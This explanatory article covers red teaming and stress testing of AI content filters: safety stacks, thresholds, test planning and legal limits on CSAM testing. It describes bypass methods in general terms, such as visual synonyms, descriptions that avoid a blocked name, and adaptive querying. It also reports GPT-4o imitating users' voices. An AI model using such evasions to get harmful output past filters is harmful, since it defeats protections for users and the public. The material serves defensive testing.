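# Stress testing AI content filters: how red teams find inputs that get past them, and how developers respond

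## How content filters on AI systems work, and what a stress test asks of them

A content filter blocks or changes a request or output that appears to break the developer's content policy, the written rules on what an AI system may produce. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators to the public use filters to block sexual and violent material, help with crimes and weapons, and many other things, such as faked pictures of real people. Filters are one kind of mitigation, a term for any measure in the model or the system around it that lowers the chance of a harmful output. Before a release, and often after it, developers have people or other AI models attack these mitigations. This exercise, called a stress test, is meant to find the inputs that get past the mitigations before the public does.

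### One request through the safety stack

A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing of a released system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes the checks around a current image generator in enough detail to follow a single request through them. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks the system to edit it to show the politician in handcuffs.

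Before the image model receives a request, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, checks it against the content policy. If the request violates the policy, the system refuses it. Otherwise the request goes to the image generation system, where a second model, which handles both text and pictures, acts as a monitor. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about the policy. It examines the user's words and the uploaded photograph. The stack also analyses the two together, since an ordinary portrait and an ordinary instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. Any violation found at this point stops generation. If there is none, the image model draws the picture, and the monitor examines it before the user sees it.

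The safety stack is the ordered series of mitigations that a request passes through. Its prompt layer consists of the filters that check the request, and its image layer consists of the filters that check uploaded or generated pictures. Some mitigations work outside the path of any single request. OpenAI filters explicit material out of the image model's training data so that the model has less of it to imitate. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look for misuse after the fact, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of it.

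A filter stack from three years earlier relied more on simple parts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers an image generator available through ChatGPT, where the chat model did much of the filtering. The chat model could refuse to write a prompt for the image model. When it did write one, it reworded the user's text, removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. Separate classifiers scanned the conversation for violations, blocklists caught forbidden words, and another classifier checked the finished image. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, though it loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against drawing women.

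The order of checks has changed little since then, but the components that make the judgements have changed more. As recently as April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described the first check as a set of safety classifiers, whereas version 2.5 uses a language model. The 2026 descriptions do not mention blocklists, though OpenAI may still use them. OpenAI also kept a form of rewriting in the thinking mode of version 2.0, which reasons before it draws, by training the model itself to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

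Developers stack filters in this way because each one eventually fails. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and says it aims to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails. It works best when the filters fail on different inputs. For instance, an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named. A list of blocked names could not have stopped this, and OpenAI added a filter on the finished images to catch them.

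### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A blocklist compares the words of a prompt with a fixed dictionary. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each item is to violate the policy, and the filter flags items that score above a threshold and lets the rest through. OpenAI offers one such classifier free to other developers. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Only six of the categories work on images. The hate categories cover only text, so a developer who used this classifier to check finished pictures would get no hate score for them.

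Different filters score inputs on different scales. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image-generator filters, used one open-source text filter that flags at 0.5 and another that flags when a measure of similarity to known harmful concepts exceeds 9.0131. A threshold therefore means little without a count of the errors the filter makes at that setting.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 requests violate the policy and the other 900 are acceptable. A classifier scores each request between 0 and 1, and the developer tries three thresholds.

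| Threshold | Violating requests caught | Violating requests missed | Acceptable requests wrongly flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 20% |

Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 85 of 100 violating requests and wrongly flags 45 of 900 acceptable ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches ten more violating requests but also blocks 135 more legitimate users from getting their picture. Raising it to 0.8 avoids most of the wrongful blocks but lets 40 violating requests through. No threshold for this classifier eliminates both kinds of error, because some acceptable requests score higher than some violating ones.

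The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the filter's scores separate the two groups. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Google's teaching material describes the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a violating request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. If the scores in the example carry no finer detail than the four bands between the thresholds, and a tie counts as half a win, the AUC is about 0.95. That is a respectable figure, but it doesn't show which threshold the developer chose, and depending on that choice the filter could miss 40 violating requests or five.

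The example also understates the problem of false alarms, because violations in real traffic are usually much rarer than one in ten. If 100 requests in 100,000 violate the policy and the threshold stays at 0.5, the filter still catches 85 of them, but it also blocks 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. About 98% of the requests it blocks therefore don't violate the policy. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against the intuitive threshold of 0.5 for this reason, and also because one kind of error is often worse than the other. A developer may accept many false alarms to block sexual images of children, but very few when the subject is a battle scene for a history lesson.

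OpenAI counts the recall of a whole filter stack as the share of violating images that either the prompt layer or the image layer catches. If each layer catches 85% and their misses are unrelated, only 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, get past both. If both layers miss the same images, 15% still get through, as they would with one layer. Adding a filter can also block more acceptable requests. Two filters that each wrongly flag 5% of them will together block nearly 10% if their errors are unrelated.

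How a classifier learns affects which items it misses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can instead take the written policy as an input along with the item to judge. This makes the policy easy to revise, but the reasoning takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can also still perform better than a reasoning model.

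For biology and self-harm, OpenAI combines the two methods. A small, fast classifier with high recall selects content that might matter, and the reasoning model reviews only that content. In the invented example, a first filter set at 0.2 would pass 275 requests to the slower model instead of 1,000. The slower model would never receive the five violating requests that scored below 0.2, so it could not catch them, however accurate it was. A tester could usefully look for more requests like those five.

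### Why ordinary traffic is a poor guide

Recall and AUC are averages over a particular collection of items, but someone who wants a forbidden picture does not draw from that collection at random. In the example, the filter at 0.5 misses 15 violating requests in 100, and a person who finds one of those 15 can reuse it and share it. If the filter stopped each attempt independently with probability 0.85, a person with ten attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attackers do better because they learn something from each refusal about what the filter blocks.

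*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the problem back through work in 2004 on inputs that defeated spam filters, long before generative AI. It distinguishes average-case performance, which training usually optimises, from worst-case performance, which is what matters under attack. With recent methods, an attacker who knows nothing about a classifier's internals can evade it by submitting inputs and observing its decisions, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers don't need sophisticated methods, either. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 evasion attempts that relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

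Classifiers are especially weak on material unlike their training examples, which gives attackers good reason to look for it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of test prompts for image generators, attributes classifiers' poor results on unseen risky content to their dependence on large, predefined datasets. Fixed test sets can hide this weakness, because a filter that does well on last year's attacks may do badly against a person who adjusts to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for a related problem, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. Defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks let through as many as 50% once the attacker could observe the outcomes and revise the attacks. Attackers can adapt to image filters in the same way, though the 50% figure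 does not apply to them.

OpenAI wrote its test prompts for Images 2.5 specifically to produce violating pictures, and it cautions that the results do not show how often such prompts occur in live use. A failure rate on a hostile test set measures how often the stack fails on those prompts, not the share of all users who receive a forbidden image.

A filter can probably never be made to stop every attacker. According to theoretical results cited by Vassilev and colleagues, if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They still recommend adversarial testing because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in.

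### Red teaming and its purposes

The attackers in a stress test are called a red team. They are people, or AI models directed by people, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", aimed at finding flaws and vulnerabilities. This definition covers much more than testing filters. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list stress testing as one of four purposes of red teaming.

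Red teams also look for new risks. Testers who tried spoken conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, and OpenAI later built defences against this. These testers explored the system with open questions, whereas stress testers start with an existing rule and barrier and check whether any input gets a violating output past the barrier.

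Red teams also bring in knowledge that the developer lacks. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments, a question that comes before any decision on what to filter. The remaining purpose is independent assessment. Results are more credible when they come from outsiders, who have less of a stake in them. A single campaign can serve several of these purposes. For example, open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 found both images prone to spread misinformation and ways around the safeguards against explicit content.

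The distinction between these purposes matters most when someone reads the results. If experts explored a model for a month but spent little of that time trying to defeat its filters, their report may be good evidence about the model's abilities but weak evidence about its filters. A useful record of a stress test includes the adversarial input (a prompt, image or conversation built to draw out a forbidden output), the output itself, and the layers that failed to stop it. The developer can then look for the family of inputs the example belongs to, which is far more useful than blocking one sentence.

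The best-known type of input that gets past filters is the visual synonym, a harmless word or phrase that produces the same picture as a blocked one. For example, "red liquid" can replace "blood". Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers used visual synonyms to get past DALL·E's defences against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

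## Planning the test: policy, attacker, testers and access

Before testing begins, the developer has to decide what will count as a failure, which attackers the testers will represent, who the testers will be and which version of the system they will attack. These decisions limit what the results can show, and most are hard to correct afterwards.

### What counts as a failure

A content policy usually tells users what they may not do. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute advises developers to rewrite each of these rules as a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "users may not make sexually explicit images" becomes "the filters must prevent users from making sexually explicit images", which a red team can test.

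The requirement still needs a precise boundary. Suppose a policy forbids sexually explicit images but allows nudity in medical pictures that are not sexualised. A nurse asks for a labelled drawing that shows how to check a breast for lumps. Another user asks for a photorealistic patient in a clinic and gets a picture posed like pornography. Someone else uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to see her undressed for a "skin examination". All three requests mention medicine and lead to pictures containing nudity. The policy allows the nurse's drawing and forbids the posed patient. It doesn't settle the case of the colleague, because the picture might look clinical and still expose a real person who never agreed to it. The developer should discover before grading starts that it needs a separate rule about real people.

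A grader can match each picture to a category or judge the harm it could do. Suppose 40 pictures in a test contain nudity, of which 28 are clinical drawings and 12 are sexualised. Matching against the category "nudity" gives 40 failures, while judging harm gives 12. If the developer then tightened the filters to stop all 40, they would also block clinical drawings like the nurse's. Matching can also miss a sexualised picture in which clothing covers every body part on the list. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it had moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" towards evaluating the risk of real harmful output. Judging harm is less consistent, though, because two graders will agree more readily on whether a picture shows a bare breast than on whether it is sexualised. The written rule therefore needs worked examples of pictures that count as failures and pictures that don't.

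Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the testing company Scale AI, recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They also score the user's request separately from the model's output. An innocent request that produces an explicit picture is a different fault from an explicit request that gets past the prompt layer but produces a fully clothed patient. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, so a test plan should include some requests like the nurse's.

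Even with a careful plan, some findings will fit no existing rule. Ahmad and colleagues describe sorting the findings as a key challenge after a campaign. OpenAI has to work out which examples an existing policy covers and, where none does, whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. Graders therefore need a third option, besides "violates" and "acceptable", for findings that no policy covers.

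### The attacker

A threat model describes who might attack the system, what they want and what resources they have. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) calls its version a "threat profile", which covers the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's contribution to each task and the harm itself.

One filter can need several attacker profiles. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may have a free account, one photograph and an evening, and will probably give up after trying a few phrases from the internet. A commercial operator may have hundreds of accounts and software that sends thousands of prompts, which is enough to search for new phrases. A developer who made ten handwritten attempts per target would learn something about how well the filter stops the teenager, but almost nothing about how well it stops the operator.

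*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Each red teamer's work produces a curve that relates the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Since most filters can eventually be evaded, this curve is more useful to the developer than a yes-or-no result. The developer can use it to judge whether the hours of work required would deter this attacker.

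The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on how the service treats suspicious accounts. Suppose a filter independently stops 85% of attempts and the service suspends an account after five blocked requests. An attacker with one account has a 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, chance of getting through at least once. A second account raises the chance to about 80%, so the threat model has to include how easily the attacker can open more accounts.

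Clymer and colleagues measure this separately. In their main test, the developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds time to their score instead of actually banning them. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Real bans would leave testers with less time to search and make the results more erratic.

Attackers as a group have far more time than any red team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes to compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the mitigations or by loosening the filters' thresholds. NIST suggests giving the team extra access or splitting a complex task into parts. If a team can't get past loosened filters, that is strong evidence that the stricter filters that ship will hold, but any inputs that do get past still have to be tried at the real settings.

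Once somebody posts a working phrase online, the teenager can use it just as effectively as the operator. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers use whatever a novice could find, including social media, other AI models and black markets.

### The testers

In-house staff know the system and can begin before the developer is willing to show it to outsiders. At OpenAI, they help decide where outside testers should concentrate, and they can do work that outsiders can't because of trade secrets or legal concerns. But staff may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the filters, so Google DeepMind's paper recommends a red team separate from the builders, inside or outside the company. Staff who own shares in the company may also have a financial interest in overlooking a serious flaw, since it can delay a launch. Clymer and colleagues would exclude contracted testers who hold equity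 in the developer.

The outside experts a developer needs depend on what it is testing. For GPT-4, a text model, OpenAI prioritized areas such as natural science and cybersecurity. For DALL·E 3, it looked more for experience with misinformation and bias in images. Outsiders also have conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues point out that many have research or business interests, and that early access gives them an advantage over competitors. A firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason not to embarrass its client.

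Contractors who specialise in evading safeguards are probably the closest match to a determined attacker. Clymer and colleagues would pay them a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and would drop those who do much worse than the rest, since bored testers stop looking for new attacks. Such a bonus can reward many variants of one trick, but paying more for new kinds of input would reduce that problem.

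Testers who speak other languages can find requests that a filter blocks in English but misses in their language, as well as innocent requests that it blocks only in their language. They may also recognise a local slur or extremist symbol that a foreign grader would let through. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that recruits universities, researchers and regional experts, partly to find emerging risks.

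Definitions differ on whether in-house work counts as red teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, while OpenAI uses the term for both internal and external teams, so it helps to check who did the attacking when comparing two companies' reports. NIST advises developers to consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for testers, though a waiver doesn't make it lawful to produce illegal material or protect testers from the effects of viewing it.

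### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a system that a red team might attack.

| Version under attack | What a test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no mitigations | What the model produces by itself, and so what the filters must stop | Whether any filter works. An unfinished model is also harder to use, so testers may underestimate the final one |
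| Before release, partial mitigations | Whether the model's own refusals hold, and where it needs outside filters | How safe the finished system will be |
| Before release, model and system mitigations | Whether inputs get past the filters together | The effect of account suspensions and later detection, if the test version lacks them |
| Live product | How the complete system performs, enforcement included | Anything in time to protect the first users |

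Testers who ask a model to edit a photograph so that a politician appears in handcuffs learn different things depending on which version they can access. Without mitigations, they learn whether the model can draw a recognisable politician under arrest. With partial mitigations, they learn whether the model refuses, and with the full stack, whether the monitor catches the finished picture. Only testing the live product shows whether OpenAI suspends someone who makes such pictures every day.

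A stress test of filters needs at least the third level, but running the same inputs at several levels shows how much each mitigation contributes. If the model without filters draws the forbidden picture in 90 of 100 trials and the full stack lets 5 through, the mitigations stopped most of them, but if the model drew it in only 6 trials, they stopped almost none. NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product.

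NIST also asks developers to consider attackers with different kinds of access, from people who can only send requests to people who have the model's code and parameters. Developers should find the least access the red team needs to succeed. Someone who has the parameters can run the model without the developer's outside filters. If anyone can download a model, its developer therefore learns little about it from testing it together with those filters.

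### The GPT-4o campaign

OpenAI moved through several of these levels in 2024 with GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases from early March to late June.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Inputs and outputs | Conversations and access |
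|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges, internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early mitigations | Images added as input | Single and longer exchanges, internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved mitigations | Images added as output | Longer exchanges, internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Live conversation in the iPhone app |

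The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part more than once. Returning testers can check whether a trick they found in an earlier phase still works, and new testers bring new ideas. The campaign was only partly a stress test, because OpenAI asked testers to explore new abilities and risks as well as attack the mitigations.

The gradual build-up suited a new kind of product because ten people could look for surprises in a rough version while OpenAI still had time to change it, and larger groups could then test the mitigations as they improved. The final phase came closest to real use, because testers spoke to the model through the app. But only phase 3 covered generated images, and its testers used the internal tool, so the campaign did not test how the finished app handled such images. Testing of the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, was still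 under way when OpenAI published the card in August.

The testers' findings led OpenAI to build several numerical evaluations, and it compared early and deployed versions of the model on some measures. When the model should have refused to identify a speaker from their voice, the early version refused 83% of the time and the deployed version 98%. When it should have complied, for instance by naming the source of a famous quotation, the score rose from 70% to 83%. More frequent refusals alone would not explain both gains, because they would have lowered the second score. OpenAI's account of the four phases omits the number of attempts and successful attacks, so readers cannot tell how much harder the mitigations became to beat between phases.

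### Instructions, interface and records

OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model, its existing safeguards, which risks to focus on and how to report results. For open exploration, OpenAI often lets testers try what they like. A stress test needs tighter instructions that name a policy line and a threat model, so that testers don't waste time on outputs the policy allows.

The interface affects what testers find. They can run hundreds of prompts automatically through an API. The consumer product shows them what a user would encounter. A specialised testing tool can display several outputs from the same prompt side by side, which helps because an image generator produces a different image each time.

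According to Ahmad and colleagues, the record of each finding commonly includes the prompt and output, the category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. A developer repairing a filter needs more information than this. The record below is for an invented picture service for a children's hospital. The service forbids pictures of clowns because some patients fear them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
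| Finding and tester | No. 17, tester 12 |
| Versions | Image model 4.1, prompt filter 7, image filter 5, all at the settings planned for release |
| Access | Full mitigations before release, through the app |
| Policy line | "No pictures of clowns, under any name" |
| Input | "A circus performer with a white face, a round red nose and enormous shoes" |
| Earlier attempts | Two, both with the word "clown", both blocked by the prompt filter |
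| Output | Saved picture of a smiling clown |
| Prompt filter | Passed it: score 0.08, threshold 0.5 |
| Image filter | Passed it: score 0.31, threshold 0.5 |
| Repeats | Clown shown to the user in 7 of 10 further trials |
| Grade | Violation; a second grader agreed |
| Risk level and reason | Low: friendly figure, no threatening scene |
| Likely family | Descriptions of a forbidden thing that avoid its name |

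The version numbers let the developer repeat the trial after a repair, and the ten repeats show that the finding was not a fluke. The developer can use the scores to decide where to begin. The hospital would need a very low threshold to catch a prompt that scored 0.08, and that would probably block many innocent prompts. The image filter came closer to recognising the clown. A tester working through the app would not normally see these scores, so the developer has to match each finding to its internal logs.

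The campaign as a whole also needs a record. NIST's list of what to record covers the risks tested, the goal given to the red team, its members' expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. It also includes how successful the team was and how it interpreted the outcome.

### Official guidance compared

NIST published its draft and the AI Security Institute published its principles within weeks of each other in early 2025. Both organizations ask the developer to identify the attackers, involve outsiders and reassess the safeguards as attacks change. The institute's steps begin with the requirement that the safeguards must meet and end with a written justification that the evidence is sufficient, which the institute would like third parties to review. NIST gives more detail on the red team, including incentives, resources and legal protection. A developer could use the institute's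 steps for the overall argument and NIST's list to run the red-team exercise. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, do something close to this in their example.

Both sets of guidance are voluntary and mainly concern serious misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A team can use them to test a rule on medical nudity, but not to write one. NIST's document was also still a draft in December 2026, when NIST listed the second public version and no final one.

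NIST's newer drafts cover related subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces guidance on automated tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened comments in November on a draft about uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. Developers can also find practical steps in the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software-security organisation. It has eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

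### Planning errors that make results useless

Development continues during a test, so testers can easily end up testing a version that will not ship. If the developer retrains the model or moves a threshold afterwards, old failures may disappear and new ones may appear, which makes both clean and bad results unreliable. Even a test of the right version soon goes out of date. OpenAI added a system card for Images 2.6 within about three months of the one for Images 2.5. At the least, a developer should freeze the version during each round of testing and repeat the successful attacks on the version it intends to release.

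A test also loses its value if the people who build the filters see the test requests in advance, because they may fit the filters to those requests without improving how well the filters stop others. Clymer and colleagues would withhold both the requests and the specific process for generating them from the builders.

When testing filters for dangerous content, red teams sometimes try to get a harmless substitute instead. NIST says the substitute should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. If the hospital's filters are stricter about clowns than about blood, failing to get a clown doesn't show whether the red team could have gotten blood.

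Poorly equipped testers also produce reassuring results. A developer might plan to publish a description of its filters at launch but withhold it from the red team, which would leave the testers with less information than real attackers. Or it might give the testers two days for a search that a real attacker would continue for months. If the developer doesn't record these limits, people who later read "no bypass found" can't tell how thorough the test was.

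## Testing for content that is illegal or dangerous to produce

A red team normally proves that a filter failed by saving the forbidden output. The children's hospital in the earlier example could keep the clown picture, generate ten more and show them to a second reviewer. If the pictures showed the sexual abuse of a child, each of those steps could be a crime. Testers who obtain instructions for making a toxin may not break any law, but they then have a copy of the information the filter should have withheld. In both cases, developers have to rely on indirect evidence or collect direct evidence under strict controls.

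### The law on child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to create or possess in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), this makes it illegal to red team a model with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. This is OpenAI's interpretation of the law, in a post that also asks for new legislation, but a developer that accepts it can't let testers check directly whether its filters block such material. OpenAI supports a New York bill that it expects to give clear legal protection to work on detecting and reducing AI-generated CSAM, but a state law could not protect testers from federal prosecution. Runway, which makes video generators, describes its testing in *Our Approach to Child Safety* as thorough "to the extent legally permissible", but readers can't tell how much testing that allows.

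Creating, possessing or distributing abuse images made with AI is also illegal under British law, as the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. In November 2025 the government acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce abuse material, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they could not check whether their safeguards worked. The same problem affected tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of people who had not consented.

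The UK government responded with an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers. The amendment replaced a narrower power in the bill to authorise tests of image generators suspected of being built for abuse. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

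According to the UK government, the bill became law on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which provide for the testing defence, came into force on 29 June. The defence will exist only once ministers have written regulations creating it and Parliament has approved them. The Secretary of State then has to authorise each tester, which needs no vote. Until then, a developer that generated abuse images for testing would have no defence under section 111.

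The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Permitted tests may investigate whether someone built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, or whether the system can be used to produce it. A stress test of an ordinary image generator would have the second purpose. The Act permits such tests but doesn't require developers to run them. When the government announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further. The defence also applies only to offences under the law of the UK's nations, so it wouldn't protect a company that ran the same test in California.

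Section 72 of the Act creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers whose models others misuse. A tester might need to possess such a generator to study it, and ministers can extend the testing defence to this offence.

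### What developers test instead

A developer can test the layers of the safety stack separately. To test the prompt layer, it can disconnect the image generator, send written requests and record which ones pass. This can't produce any images, but lawyers should still review the requests because some written material is also illegal. The test shows which requests would reach the model, but not what the model would draw or whether the image layer would block the result.

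The image layer needs images, but few organisations may lawfully hold images of child abuse. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier for previously unidentified abuse images. Some developers train it on confirmed abuse images, with help from a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, neither of which needs abuse images for training.

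The combined method is easier to test lawfully, because a developer can measure the nudity detector on pictures of adults and the age estimator on ordinary photographs of people whose ages it knows. But the combination can miss more than either part does separately. Suppose the detector catches 95% of nudity, the estimator recognises 90% of children, and their errors are unrelated. If the system flags a picture only when both signals agree, it catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the pictures that contain both. Requiring agreement therefore lowers recall, unlike adding a filter that can block a picture by itself, which raises it. The real figure could be lower than 85.5%, since François and colleagues warn that such systems miss abuse images that don't show the particular signals they look for. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal those misses.

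Developers can identify known abuse images without keeping copies. Software turns an image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed cases. Perceptual hashes still match after someone resizes or compresses the image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI checks for known material against a library from Thorn, an organisation that builds child-safety tools, and runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for new material. A newly generated image matches no existing hash, so hash matching can screen uploads and training data but can't show whether a generator's output filter works.

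Removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Runway says it also keeps sexual content involving adults out of its training data.

General-purpose filters are a poor substitute for specialised ones. OpenAI's free moderation classifier has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text, and OpenAI warns developers not to use the classifier in place of dedicated detection. For Images 2.0, OpenAI reports running several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but it doesn't describe them or give results.

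Real attempts at abuse provide some of the evidence that testers are not allowed to create. OpenAI monitors its services for these attempts, bans the accounts and reports the users to NCMEC, and it has found patterns of abuse that go beyond asking for a picture. The drawback is that offenders are then the first to test the complete set of safeguards under realistic conditions.

A lawful test of filters for adult sexual content may still produce a picture of someone who appears to be a child. OpenAI's guide tells developers to decide in advance who reviews reports and how to escalate urgent cases, and a red team needs the same plan. Before they start, testers should know when to stop, whom to tell, and that they must not share such a picture as a finding.

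### What classifier developers publish

A developer that can't run the decisive test depends heavily on the accuracy of its classifier. François and colleagues argued in April 2026 that buyers had almost no way to judge that accuracy. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images existed, and buyers often couldn't find out how a product worked, let alone how often it missed AI-generated images or how its errors varied with a child's skin tone or age. Without these error rates, a safety team may choose the wrong threshold, assign its human reviewers badly or give up on the tool.

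François and colleagues proposed that vendors publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, performance and limits. Model cards are common elsewhere in AI, but sellers of abuse classifiers faced little competitive pressure to be open. The test data is also illegal for most people to hold, and no vendor wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures without a competitor's results for comparison. François and colleagues suggested that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive standardised scores without seeing the images.

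In November OpenAI published the first such card, the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026), with a classifier that it offers free to approved organisations. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and evaluation. The card covers photographs and AI-generated images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and was not tested on video. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was a launch partner, and François is its founding president, so its praise for the card is not independent.

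The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often, a gap that a high average score could have hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the test set may not match real material and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They also note that nobody can say whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no comparable figures.

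OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 250 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 250. Its precision, the share of flagged items that violate the policy, would rise from 25% to about 48%. This comparison leaves out any abusive images that both tools missed.

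Three early partners measured different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is recall on one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. None of these results measures how often a determined user could get abuse material out of an image generator.

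### The biological test of Images 2.0

Filters for dangerous knowledge are usually easier to test lawfully than filters for illegal content, but the results are harder to grade. Most people can recognise a picture of a clown, while very few can tell whether a tidy diagram of a laboratory procedure would work. A diagram with a serious error might not help anyone.

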